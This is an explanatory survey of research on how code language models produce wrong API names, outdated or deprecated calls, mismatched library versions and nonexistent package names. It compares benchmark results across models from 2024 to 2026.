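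API names are only partly predictable. Suppose a naming convention gives the correct name for 80 of 100 functions that a model has never seen. A model that follows the convention makes 20 errors, whereas one that guessed at random would make nearly 100. But the 20 wrong names follow the same convention as the 80 right ones, so they look just as plausible to a programmer. Conventions reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to notice. Gao and colleagues describe this as a general tension, in which a model must go beyond its training examples to be useful but increases the risk of false output by doing so.

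Parameter names can mislead models in the same way, even for common functions. The frequently used AWS function `complete_lifecycle_action` accepts parameters named `LifecycleHookName` and `LifecycleActionToken`. In one CloudAPIBench task, CodeGemma-7B passed it `LifecycleHookToken`, a nonexistent parameter that combines parts of the two real names.

Studies differ in how often models get the name of an API wrong and how often they get only the parameters wrong. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), models wrote tests for existing software projects in several programming languages. Most of their API errors involved packages or functions that did not exist. Wrong arguments or types made up less than 10 percent of the API errors in most languages, but 21 to 33 percent in Julia. About a third of GPT-4o's failures on rare cloud functions involved wrong arguments.

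### Whether rarity is the cause

CloudAPIBench shows that models make more errors with rare functions, but rarity may not be the only reason. The benchmark also provides little evidence about the effect of missing documentation, because every function in it had an official description, which the researchers used to produce the comment for the task. The low-frequency functions instead lacked examples in public code.

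Matching the number of required parameters removed one alternative explanation, but rare functions may differ from common ones in other ways. Many are new, and some may have appeared after a model's training cutoff, which is an extreme form of sparse coverage. Others belong to specialized services with long or unusual names. The counting method could exaggerate this difference because it matches names, so a generic name shared by several services receives a higher count, and generic names are probably easier to guess. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their counts contain some errors.

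In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled how rare facts were in a model's training data. They first used 10,000 statements about films and a very simple model that predicts each item from the one before it, and repeated each fact a randomly drawn number of times. As the share of facts appearing only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements the model produced rose from almost zero to about 50 percent. It stayed below the singleton rate partly because the models also became less calibrated, which the bound allows for.

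The researchers then fine-tuned four small language models on artificial biographies. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The training set stayed the same size, but the share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Again, models made fewer false statements when fewer of the biographies appeared only once. The common and rare biographies came from the same generator, so this is good evidence that frequency itself matters. However, the models were versions of T5 and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, and the facts were about people, not APIs.

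Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *CODESYNC*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 example calls to each of 32 APIs from popular Python libraries. Ten calls per API gave better results than five, but further examples added little. This does not show that ten examples are generally enough, because the model already knew older versions of these APIs from its original training, and the score measured how closely its output resembled a reference call, not whether the code ran.

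The kind of example matters as well as the number. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained models on the API of cyclopts, a Python library, using a version newer than the models' original training data. When the training text listed each signature three times, a model with four billion parameters memorized the listings but could name the parameter at a given position in a signature in only 2.7 percent of questions. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a library's source code alone did not effectively teach models to use the library. Counting definitions and calls equally, as CloudAPIBench does, may therefore overestimate how much a model has learned about some functions.

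*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.2, on matching medical terms to standard codes. It found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often models invented a code for it. However, it measured how common concepts were in its test data, which may not reflect how often the codes appeared in training. Medical codes also offer fewer clues than function names, so the result may not apply to APIs.

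Another way to test the cause is to supply the missing fact and see whether the error disappears. For *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected functions that developers had added or changed after December 2023. For each model, they kept only the tasks it failed three times without help. Their main set had 1,670 tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model.

Without help, this model used the wrong function, invented one or avoided the right one in 83.1 percent of the tasks. When the prompt included the function's name, that fell to 41.9 percent. The model then used wrong arguments in 19.4 percent of the tasks, and adding a description of the parameters cut this to 6.6 percent. Each piece of information reduced the matching kind of error, which is strong evidence that the model had lacked it. The remaining failures show that giving the model a function's name is not always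 enough for it to use the function.

The researchers had selected tasks that the model could not do, so the 83.1 percent is not an ordinary error rate. The set also includes functions whose signatures had changed, and the model may have remembered an older version. Liu and colleagues designed the benchmark so that others can rebuild it for each new model, since functions unfamiliar to one model may be common in the training data of the next.

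## APIs that changed after the model learned them

A model that saw a function thousands of times in training can still write a call that fails, because most of those examples predate a change to the function. Low token probabilities are often a sign that the model learned a name poorly, but an outdated name may still have a high probability because the model learned it well.

### Changes after the cutoff and before it

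Suppose the developers of the made-up tide library rename `tidebook.height` to `tidebook.level` a month after a model's training cutoff. The training data contains only the old name, so the model will keep writing it unless the prompt supplies the new one. *When LLMs Lag Behind* found that models sometimes write an old name even when the prompt supplies the new one.

If the developers had made the change a year before the cutoff, the training data would also contain the new name, and probably the release notes announcing it. But it would still contain the code that programmers wrote before the change, and there may be far more of that than code using the new name.

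In a hypothetical example, programmers publish 1,000 calls to `tidebook.height` every year for five years. The developers then rename the function `tidebook.level`, and 600 of the next year's 1,000 calls use the new name. Training data collected at the end of that year contains 6,000 calls, of which only 10 percent use the new name. If programmers also update 22 percent of the 5,000 older calls, the share that McDonnell and colleagues measured in Android apps, the new name appears in 1,700 calls, or about 28 percent.

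If no old calls were rewritten and the new name stayed at 60 percent of new calls, it would take 25 years to become as common as the old one. Even if every programmer switched after the first year, it would take almost five more years. The 28 percent is also optimistic, because rewriting a call in one project does not remove it from copies of that project, or from tutorials and forum answers that quote it.

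The new name's share of the training data can differ greatly from its share of the model's answers. If nothing in the prompt favours either name, a calibrated model gives the old name a probability of about 90 percent without rewriting and 72 percent with it. With greedy decoding, the model writes the old name every time in both cases. But other code in the prompt can make the new name more probable than the old one.

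### When a model's knowledge really ends

Companies that train models usually publish a training cutoff date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested how well these dates describe what a model has learned from a source that people keep editing. It defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. This date may be much earlier than the published one.

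The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff. The method doesn't require access to the training data, but the researchers chose models with public or well-described data to check the results.

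Three families of models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models' training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on versions of the articles from around the middle of 2019.

Cheng and colleagues found that over 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in the RedPajama data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new editions still contain much old text. Software for removing duplicates had also missed many near-copies, some differing only in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile's builders had avoided the problem by including their Wikipedia copy three times, enough to outweigh stray older versions. A model trained on the Pile without this repetition had an earlier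 effective cutoff.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test used encyclopedia articles. The same probably happens with code, since old tutorials stay online and programmers copy functions between projects. A model with a published cutoff of 2025 could then have an effective cutoff several years earlier for a particular library.

Published cutoff dates can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past the stated cutoff, in part because the date may cover only the first stage of training. Asking the model for its cutoff is not reliable either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) used questions about dated events to estimate that the knowledge of xAI's Grok-4 ran to late 2024. This agreed with xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave November 2023 when asked.

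### How often models write deprecated calls

Wang and colleagues measured outdated API calls in ordinary code completion. They read the documentation and changelogs of eight Python libraries (NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn, SciPy, seaborn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers), covering versions released since January 2019, and identified 145 pairs of deprecated APIs and their replacements. They then searched public code and found 9,022 functions that used a deprecated API and 19,103 that used a replacement.

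They cut each function off just before the line with the call and had seven models write the next line, using 28,125 prompts per model. The models ranged from CodeGen-350M, which has 350 million weights, to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. The prompts didn't specify a library version unless the existing code happened to mention it.

A completion could contain the deprecated API, its replacement or something else. If D is the number of completions with the deprecated API, R the number with the replacement and N the number of prompts, the two measures are:

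API usage plausibility = (D + R) / N

deprecated usage rate = D / (D + R)

Suppose a model writes the deprecated API 8 times and the replacement 12 times in 100 completions. Its plausibility is 20 percent (20 of 100), and its deprecated usage rate is 40 percent (8 of 20).

| Model | Plausibility | Deprecated usage, outdated code | Deprecated usage, current code | Deprecated usage, all code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
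| CodeGen-350M | 11.0 | 77.7 | 9.0 | 24.9 |
| CodeGen-2B | 18.8 | 89.6 | 11.3 | 32.6 |
| CodeGen-6B | 22.7 | 90.0 | 11.1 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 11.0 | 69.7 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 9.3 | 79.4 | 17.0 | 34.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.4 | 86.9 | 12.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2 | 85.7 | 17.8 | 37.4 |

The deprecated usage rate was 70 to 90 percent when the surrounding code came from an outdated function and 9 to 18 percent when it came from a current one. The overall range of 25 to 38 percent therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts, about two-thirds of which came from current functions. With equal numbers of each, CodeLlama's rate would have been about 47 percent instead of 34.

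These rates exclude completions that used neither API. Those made up at least three-quarters of each model's output, and some may have been reasonable alternatives. Across all completions, CodeLlama used a deprecated API about 8 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 about 5 percent.

The high rate in outdated code is also not an error rate. A project that still runs an old version of PyTorch may need the old call, and the model is then right to use it. The models may also have memorized some of the original lines in training, since the functions came from public repositories.

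The 9 to 18 percent in current code is better evidence of staleness. The programmer had already moved to the new API, and the lines above the call often showed this, but the models still sometimes wrote the old name.

### Why some changes are harder to learn than others

The six open models also gave higher probabilities to old names when the surrounding code was outdated, and to new names when it was current. Wang and colleagues scored each name by feeding its tokens to a model one at a time after the prompt and summing their log probabilities.

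This scoring method favours short names, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. `torch.lstsq` therefore has an advantage over `torch.linalg.lstsq` regardless of context. But the same pairs of names appear in both sets of prompts, so length is unlikely to explain why the preference reversed.

If models select between old and new names based on the surrounding code, they should make the most errors when that code is the same before and after a change. For instance, SciPy's developers moved the function `comb`, which counts combinations, from `scipy.misc` to `scipy.special`. Programmers still use it for the same tasks and pass it the same data, so the preceding lines contain little evidence of which module is the right one.

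To test this, the researchers listed the variables and function calls in the outdated and current code for each library. They divided the number of names that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. A score of 1 would mean both used exactly the same names.

Transformers, a library for running language models, had the highest similarity score, 0.672, and deprecated usage rates of 40 to 100 percent. PyTorch scored 0.126 and had rates of 50 to 70 percent. NumPy and scikit-learn scored about 0.06 and had rates below 20 percent. Deprecated usage seems to rise with similarity, but the pattern is far from exact. Seaborn, a charting library, had the lowest similarity but rates of 20 to 60 percent. Some libraries also contributed very little data, with only three API pairs for NumPy and 163 prompts for Transformers.

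This result is awkward for library developers because the kind of change that is easiest for programmers to adopt may be the hardest for models. When an API moves but its usage stays the same, a programmer can often update the code with a search and replace, but a model may confuse the old and new names because both fit the same contexts. Automatic replacement, which Wang and colleagues also tried, suits these cases.

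### Testing models on a stated version

The correct API call for a project is often an older one. To choose which versions to test, *LibEvoBench* used about 70,000 dependency files from public projects, in which developers record the library versions they use. Many projects specified versions well behind the latest release. A useful model therefore has to write code for the version a project runs, and several benchmarks test this by stating the version in the prompt.

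*VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains code for more than 300 Python libraries and over 2,000 versions released across nine years. In the basic task, the model receives the library's name and version, a description of what the code should do, and a snippet with one name hidden. It must supply that name exactly. In harder tasks, the model must fill in a hidden line or block, or convert code from one version to another.

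Accuracy on the hidden names declined from library versions released in 2015 to those released in 2023. Older versions have had more time to accumulate in the training data, which would explain the decline, though some of the latest releases may also have come after the models' cutoffs. Models did better with APIs that developers had just added or were about to remove than with those in between. Wu and colleagues suggest that new and deprecated APIs get more attention in documentation and online discussion.

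Stating the version in the prompt made almost no difference. On tasks with runnable tests, GPT-4o filled in 71.15 percent of the hidden names correctly with the version and 71.01 percent without it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B also gained less than one point. Removing the import statements lowered GPT-4o's score by 18 points. The models may have learned few connections between version numbers and names. But many of the APIs in VersiCode did not change between versions, and a version number cannot help with those.

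GitChameleon, another benchmark from 2024, addressed this weakness by building its problems around version-specific changes and running the code models wrote. It had only 116 problems, each with one handwritten test. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to 328 problems from 26 Python libraries. Each problem concerns a documented breaking change, and most of the versions date from 2021 to 2023, before the training cutoffs of most models tested. The prompt states the version, and hidden tests run the code with that version installed.

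In one problem, the model must use seaborn 0.13.0 to draw a violin plot, a chart of how data are distributed. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the `bw` parameter, which seaborn's developers had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, so the solution failed the test.

The largest commercial models generally solved 48 to 51 percent of the problems in 2025. OpenAI's o1 did best at 51.2 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 50.0 percent. Models solved 55 to 65 percent of problems about changes in what a function does, but only 25 to 50 percent of those about newly added features. Many of the new-feature problems probably involve sparse coverage, since a new feature has few examples to learn from and no old version to confuse it with.

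Misra and colleagues also tried searching 536 documents and adding the three best matches to the prompt, which raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5 to 58.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score with documentation, at 59.4 percent. The search found only about half of the relevant documents, which may have caused some of the remaining failures.

Error feedback generally helped more. When a model's first solution failed, it received the error from a visible test and tried again, with hidden tests used for the final score. GPT-4.1 reached 63.4 percent this way, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 44.2 to 70.4 percent. Some of the gain may come from the wording of the errors. In the seaborn problem, the message included both correct parameter names, which is close to supplying documentation. Scores also rose more on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, so some repairs passed the visible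 test without fully solving the problem.

*LibEvolutionEval* (Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tested models on completing code within a line across eight libraries, including PyTorch and Matplotlib. It found that performance varied considerably as developers introduced, modified and deprecated APIs. *LibEvoBench* criticizes the test for mostly covering APIs that never changed, and for mixing version errors with other false names in its scoring.

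A newer benchmark, VersionExec, focuses on tasks where the library version matters. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes how the benchmark's developers looked for APIs that behave differently or do not exist in an older version of a library. They had a model write solutions and discarded every task whose solution ran correctly in both the old and new environments. This selection makes the benchmark good for comparing models on version errors, but a low score would be weak evidence of how often such errors occur in everyday work.

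### Scores for models from 2026

*LibEvoBench*, from June 2026, has the most extensive results for recent models. It contains about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In one task, the model completes a call in real code from a project whose library version is known. In another, it names an API from its description. In the last, it writes an API's complete signature from the API's name and a version.

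The benchmark compares stable APIs, which kept the same signature in every version covered, with evolving ones, which developers added, removed or changed. Questions about both come from the same libraries and use the same prompts, so the difference in scores roughly measures how much API changes lower a model's performance. The table shows average scores out of 100 for ten of the thirteen models.

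| Model | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

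Every model did worse on evolving APIs than on stable ones, and the gap was widest for the most recent library versions. Scores on stable APIs hardly varied between versions. Three more libraries, including the web framework Django, showed the same pattern.

Comparing library release dates with models' published training cutoffs helps separate the two kinds of staleness. Among models with cutoffs partway through the period that the library versions covered, scores on evolving APIs fell by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had more trouble with evolving APIs in newer versions, even though their cutoffs were later than every version tested. *LibEvoBench* attributes the decline to the amount of code that programmers had written for each version by training time, but the researchers did not count that code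 directly.

Outdated names were rare, which complicates this explanation. When GPT-5.5 completed PyTorch calls that involved evolving APIs, it chose a real but wrong function 5.1 percent of the time and an unknown one 3.7 percent of the time. Only 0.4 percent of its answers were names from another version. For each of the three libraries, that share was at most 2.5 percent for every model.

When GPT-5.5 wrote out PyTorch signatures that had changed between versions, 6.3 percent of the parameters it listed came from another version and 6.5 percent appeared in none of the versions examined. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 11.5 and 27.0 percent. Some of the parameters that appeared in none of the versions may still have been valid, because a Python function can accept parameters that its signature does not list.

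*LibEvoBench* concludes that models mostly confuse versions and rarely invent things, but its counts support this better for parameters than for names. The evolving group also includes recently added functions. Models may get these wrong because coverage of them is sparse, which alone would make the newest versions look hardest.

Wang and colleagues found far more deprecated names than *LibEvoBench* did, mainly because they measured a narrower set of cases. They used only prompts from functions that had called one of 145 deprecated APIs or its replacement, and calculated the rate only from completions that used one of the two. *LibEvoBench* covers thousands of APIs, most of which have no deprecated counterpart. It also treats an API as present as long as the official documentation lists it, so using a deprecated function that still works does not count as an error. Together, the results suggest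 that outdated names are uncommon overall but frequent for certain functions.

### Which version a model chooses

Models also make claims about library versions, for example when they list libraries for the user to install. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked for code with a version number of the model's choice beside each imported library.

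The median version each model chose was released 9 to 31 months before the model's cutoff, with GPT-5.4's at about 16 months. The models also often chose the same version of a library. When they gave a version of Requests, a library for fetching web pages, they chose 2.31.0 in 75 percent of cases, although the library has had more than 50 releases. For NumPy, they chose 1.24.3 in 43 percent of cases. The models seem to choose the versions that appear most often in dependency files and tutorials, and a version that was popular for a long time appears in many more of these than its successor.

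Both ends of the 9-to-31-month range are doubtful. The developers of the two models concerned, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, had not published cutoffs, so the researchers asked the models for them. Such answers can be wrong by a year, as Grok-4's was. Papers can disagree even about published cutoffs. Wang, Wu and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.6's in May 2025, while *LibEvoBench* puts it in August. Release dates are firmer evidence. Qwen3.5-397B was released in February 2026, and its median choice dated from June 2023.

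About 11 percent of the version numbers did not match any published release. Most were plausible fabrications. For example, several models gave version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, an image-processing package whose real version numbers have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74.

Six models gave NumPy 2.2.5, which was released in April 2025, after all of their listed cutoffs. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models extrapolated from earlier version numbers. This is possible, but some of the models may have been trained on data from after their listed cutoffs.

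The chosen versions often didn't work with the code. The researchers installed them under Python 3.12 and ran a program that checks code for errors such as missing functions. Depending on the model, 20 to 63 percent of the programs passed. The most common problem was that the libraries could not be installed together or at all, sometimes because old releases relied on a module since removed from Python. In other cases, the libraries installed but the code used functions that the chosen version lacked. The checker also counted faults unrelated to versions, such as malformed code, so the pass rates somewhat understate compatibility.

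Asking for a separate dependency file changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.4 gave versions for 95 percent of libraries when it had to write them beside the imports, but for only 6 percent when it wrote the file. If the file gives no version, an installer usually picks the latest compatible release, so the user may run code written for an older API with a library version newer than any in the training data.

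### Whether larger and newer models do better

Larger models learn more APIs, but size does little to make them use current APIs instead of deprecated ones. In Wang and colleagues' study, the deprecated usage rate rose from 24.9 percent for the smallest CodeGen model to 34.2 percent for the largest. Most of the increase came from outdated code, where the larger models followed the existing style more closely. This may help in projects that need the old calls.

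Cheng and colleagues compared five sizes of Pythia and three of LLaMA, two families of open models. Within each family, the effective cutoff for Wikipedia was the same at every size. Models in the same family had learned from the same text, so a larger one reproduced the same mixture of old and new versions more accurately.

The results for the Qwen3.5 models on APIs were similar. Going from 35 billion to 397 billion parameters added 14 points to the score on evolving APIs but 17 points to the score on stable ones, so the gap between the two scores widened. Scores for all three model sizes fell at nearly the same rate as library versions got newer. When choosing versions, two Qwen3 models of very different sizes but the same cutoff had median lags of 21 and 19 months.

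Newer models have improved more clearly, though not steadily. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did no better on evolving APIs than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 scored about 15 points higher and cut the gap by more than half. Part of this improvement may come from the benchmark's library versions staying the same while each new generation of models is trained on more code written for them. A release that was new when GPT-4.1 was trained had been in use for much longer by GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. The higher score does not mean GPT-5.5 would do as well on a library released a month before its own cutoff.

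*LibEvoBench* repeated the PyTorch questions for three models with reasoning switched on, so that they worked through each problem before answering. Scores rose, but the gap between stable and evolving APIs was still wider in the newest version than in the oldest. For GPT-5.1, it grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points with reasoning, compared with 7.5 to 24.8 without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it grew from 4.7 to 10.9 points with reasoning, compared with 5.6 to 11.5 without it. Reasoning also helped the models make slightly more use of a stated version, with a gain of under three points.

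A model could avoid the problem by looking up the API, provided that something prompts it to. In a further test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool, turned reasoning on and stated the PyTorch version in each of 16,444 completion tasks, but the model never searched.

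## Packages that do not exist

Researchers can count invented packages more exactly than other fabricated API claims, although they still have to settle what counts as a package name. Package names are easy to check because a package registry has a complete list of what developers can install from it. PyPI lists about 857,000 names for Python, and npm lists about 4.2 million for JavaScript. Checking whether a model invented a function is harder, because a researcher may have to search years of releases.

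### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models thousands of Python programming tasks, repeated the test in JavaScript with 14 of the models, and collected 576,000 code samples. Most later work starts from their paper, *We Have a Package for You!*

A program's import statements do not reliably show which packages it needs. For example, code that uses the `opencv-python` package imports a module called `cv2`. The researchers therefore took package names from any install commands the models wrote. They also asked each model which packages its code required and, separately, which packages would help with the original task.

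Of the 2.23 million package names collected, 19.7 percent were missing from the registries' January 2024 lists. The average rate of missing names was 5.2 percent for the commercial models, which were all versions of GPT, and 21.7 percent for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.59 percent in Python and 4.00 percent in JavaScript.

These rates could be too low, because attackers may already have registered some of the invented names, which would then count as real. The Python rates could also be too high, because modules such as `math` come with the language and have no entry on PyPI, so a simple comparison with PyPI's list treats them as invented. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that this mistake raised Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points in their tests.

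### The same prompts in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. The first versions of the paper compared package names with lists from 2025. The fourth version, from November 2026, replaced those results with ones from checking the names against the live registries.

Each name went through two independent lookups, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it. If a package existed but was created after the model's answer, Churilov still treated the name as invented. The new version also used a table of about 1,157 common module names, so it no longer counted correct imports such as `cv2` as invented packages.

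These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were module names of real packages and 51 referred to packages that had existed when the model answered. Most of the rest were names that no registry would accept.

The table shows the corrected results in percent. A mention is one reference to a package, and an answer can contain several.

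| Model | Invented, all mentions | Invented, Python | Invented, JavaScript | Answers with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

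Churilov concludes that the five models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024. The overall figures support this, but the rates for the two languages seem to have moved in different directions. In JavaScript, the GPT models of 2024 had rates of 4.00 to 8.65 percent, and all five newer models had lower rates. In Python, the older models had rates of 3.59 to 5.76 percent, and none of the newer models beat GPT-4 Turbo.

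Differences in method may explain some of this. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the answers, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking models for lists. In Python, module names missing from the table of 1,157 also still count as invented. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates.

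DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, now names nonexistent packages at a rate within the range of commercial models, though the DeepSeek service may have switched to a newer model during the test. Small open models still do much worse. Djire and colleagues asked eight models with one to eight billion parameters to recommend packages in four languages. Between 16.1 and 47.9 percent of the names did not exist, even after the researchers corrected for standard modules.

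### What refusals do to the rate

In the table, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of package mentions that are invented but the lowest share of answers that contain an invented package. It refused almost a third of the prompts, and because a refusal mentions no packages, it lowers the second share without affecting the first. Excluding refusals, about 3.1 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's answers contained an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the five models.

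A high refusal rate does not show that a model is careful about package names. Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code, including when it replied "none". Many of the prompts are questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, and some of those need no code. GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning to save money, which may have affected both its refusals and its errors.

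### Whether recent topics raise the rate

The four sets of prompts allow a comparison between older and newer topics. Spracklen and colleagues built them in early 2024, so the "last year" sets cover 2023.

For the Stack Overflow sets, the researchers chose 240 topic tags and took the 20 questions with the most votes under each, once from 2023 and once from all earlier years. For the other two sets, they took the descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each language and had a language model turn each description into a programming task. One set covers packages that were popular in 2023, and the other covers packages that were popular before then. They kept packages that were on both lists in only one set. They don't say clearly which, but their explanation implies that the 2023 set kept only newly popular packages.

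| Source of the prompts | Before 2023 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 2.28 | 3.10 |
| Tasks written from package descriptions | 4.79 | 5.44 |

These are the percentages of mentions that were invented, across all five of Churilov's models. Each model did worse on the 2023 prompts in both comparisons. In the original study, all 16 models had also done worse on the 2023 prompts in Python, by about 10 percent on average. (One sentence in that paper gives the opposite direction, but the rest of the paper contradicts it.)

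Training cutoffs no longer explain the increase for at least one newer model, as they seemed to in 2024, when some of these topics came after the models' cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff is in 2025, so its training data could cover 2023 thoroughly, but its fabrication rate still rose from 2.00 to 2.56 percent on the Stack Overflow questions and from 4.56 to 5.13 percent on the written tasks.

However, the sets differ in more than age. Older questions had many years to collect votes, and the ones with the most votes are probably basic, such as how to merge two dictionaries in Python, which needs no package. The top questions of a single year are probably more specialized. A package that became popular in 2023 also has fewer tutorials and example programs than one that programmers have used for a decade. Sparse coverage could explain the higher rates, but the comparison can't separate a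 topic's age from how much people have written about it.

The kind of prompt mattered more than its age. Tasks written from package descriptions led to nonexistent packages about twice as often as Stack Overflow questions from the same period, perhaps because each task describes a job that a particular package does. Spracklen and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, with higher rates on Stack Overflow questions in 29 of 30 tests. This may be because their request for helpful packages required the response to begin with a package name, even if the question didn't call for one.

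### When the user names the package

In these tests, the model chose the packages, but users can also ask for a package that does not exist, for instance because they misremember its name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 requests that no correct program could satisfy. Some were for impossible algorithms, and others named packages, modules or features that the researchers had made up.

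When a request named a non-existent npm package, the models wrote code for it 94 percent of the time. The rate was 87 percent for Rust packages and 63 percent for PyPI packages. These figures include answers that warned the package might not exist but used it anyway. Across all 270 requests, about two-thirds of the failures included no warning.

DeepSeek V3.2 was asked how to load settings from a file with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a package that does not exist, and it supplied an install command, example code, several options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this prompt. DeepSeek V3.2 failed on all 22 requests that named a made-up npm or Rust package, although fewer than 5 percent of the packages it mentioned in Churilov's test were invented.

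Misspelled names caused far less trouble. When a request misspelled the name of a real package, the models went along with it only 14 percent of the time and usually corrected it. A misspelling resembles a name that appears often in the training data, so the model can correct it. A made-up name with ordinary spelling offers no such clue and may look to the model much like one of the millions of real packages that hardly appear in that data.

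This may be why model size helped so little with made-up packages. For npm and Rust packages, the failure rate fell only from 100 percent for the smallest models to 85 percent for the largest, compared with a fall from 84 to 32 percent on requests for impossible algorithms and similar tasks. A larger model can learn a general rule about what no algorithm can do, but it can't use a general rule to work out which package names are taken.

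Models also failed more often when the request was phrased as needing an example for internal documentation. They failed on 64 percent of these requests, compared with 43 or 44 percent of those phrased as a learner's question or a casual one. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models comply more readily when a task sounds like approved, routine work. However, each request appeared in only one phrasing, so the groups contain different tasks. The 21-point difference could also plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 34 points. These figures cover all kinds of impossible requests, not just those involving packages.

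*Names Can Hurt* (2026) had a more encouraging result. A locally run model received ten prompts that named made-up Python packages, and it tried to install only one of those packages under the requested name. In six cases it used real packages instead, and in the other three it chose a similar name, such as `fastyaml` for `fastyamlparser`. Ten prompts and one model are too few to weigh against the larger study. The test also measured which packages the model tried to install, and a model may be more careful when installing packages than when writing an explanation.

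### The names that every model invents

In 2024, 81 percent of invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. But Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names make up less than 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42 percent of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363).

Just over half of the 104 differ from a registered name by a single character. There are so many registered names that some of these matches will be coincidences, but many are probably slight errors in the name of the package the code needed. In the 2024 study, which covered all invented Python names rather than only the shared ones, just 13.4 percent were within two characters of a real name.

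Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies would make the same mistake. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, and all the companies train on similar public text. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. For example, programs that use the web framework Ember import modules such as `@ember/service`. These look like npm packages, but they come inside Ember's main package, so nobody can install them separately.

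### Which causes the evidence supports

Sparse coverage in the training data explains much of this. Models invented packages more often for specialized tasks and newer topics. Spracklen and colleagues found that models recommending a wider range of packages also invented more of them. A model that recommends only a few well-known packages rarely has to produce names that appear infrequently in its training data.

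The researchers also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 39 percent of cases, the name never came back, as we would expect if the model gave many names a similar, low probability. In 43 percent of cases, it came back all ten times, so the model apparently gave that false name a high probability. A shortage of examples does not explain this result as well. Informal names in tutorials could, in which case the cause would be faulty documentation.

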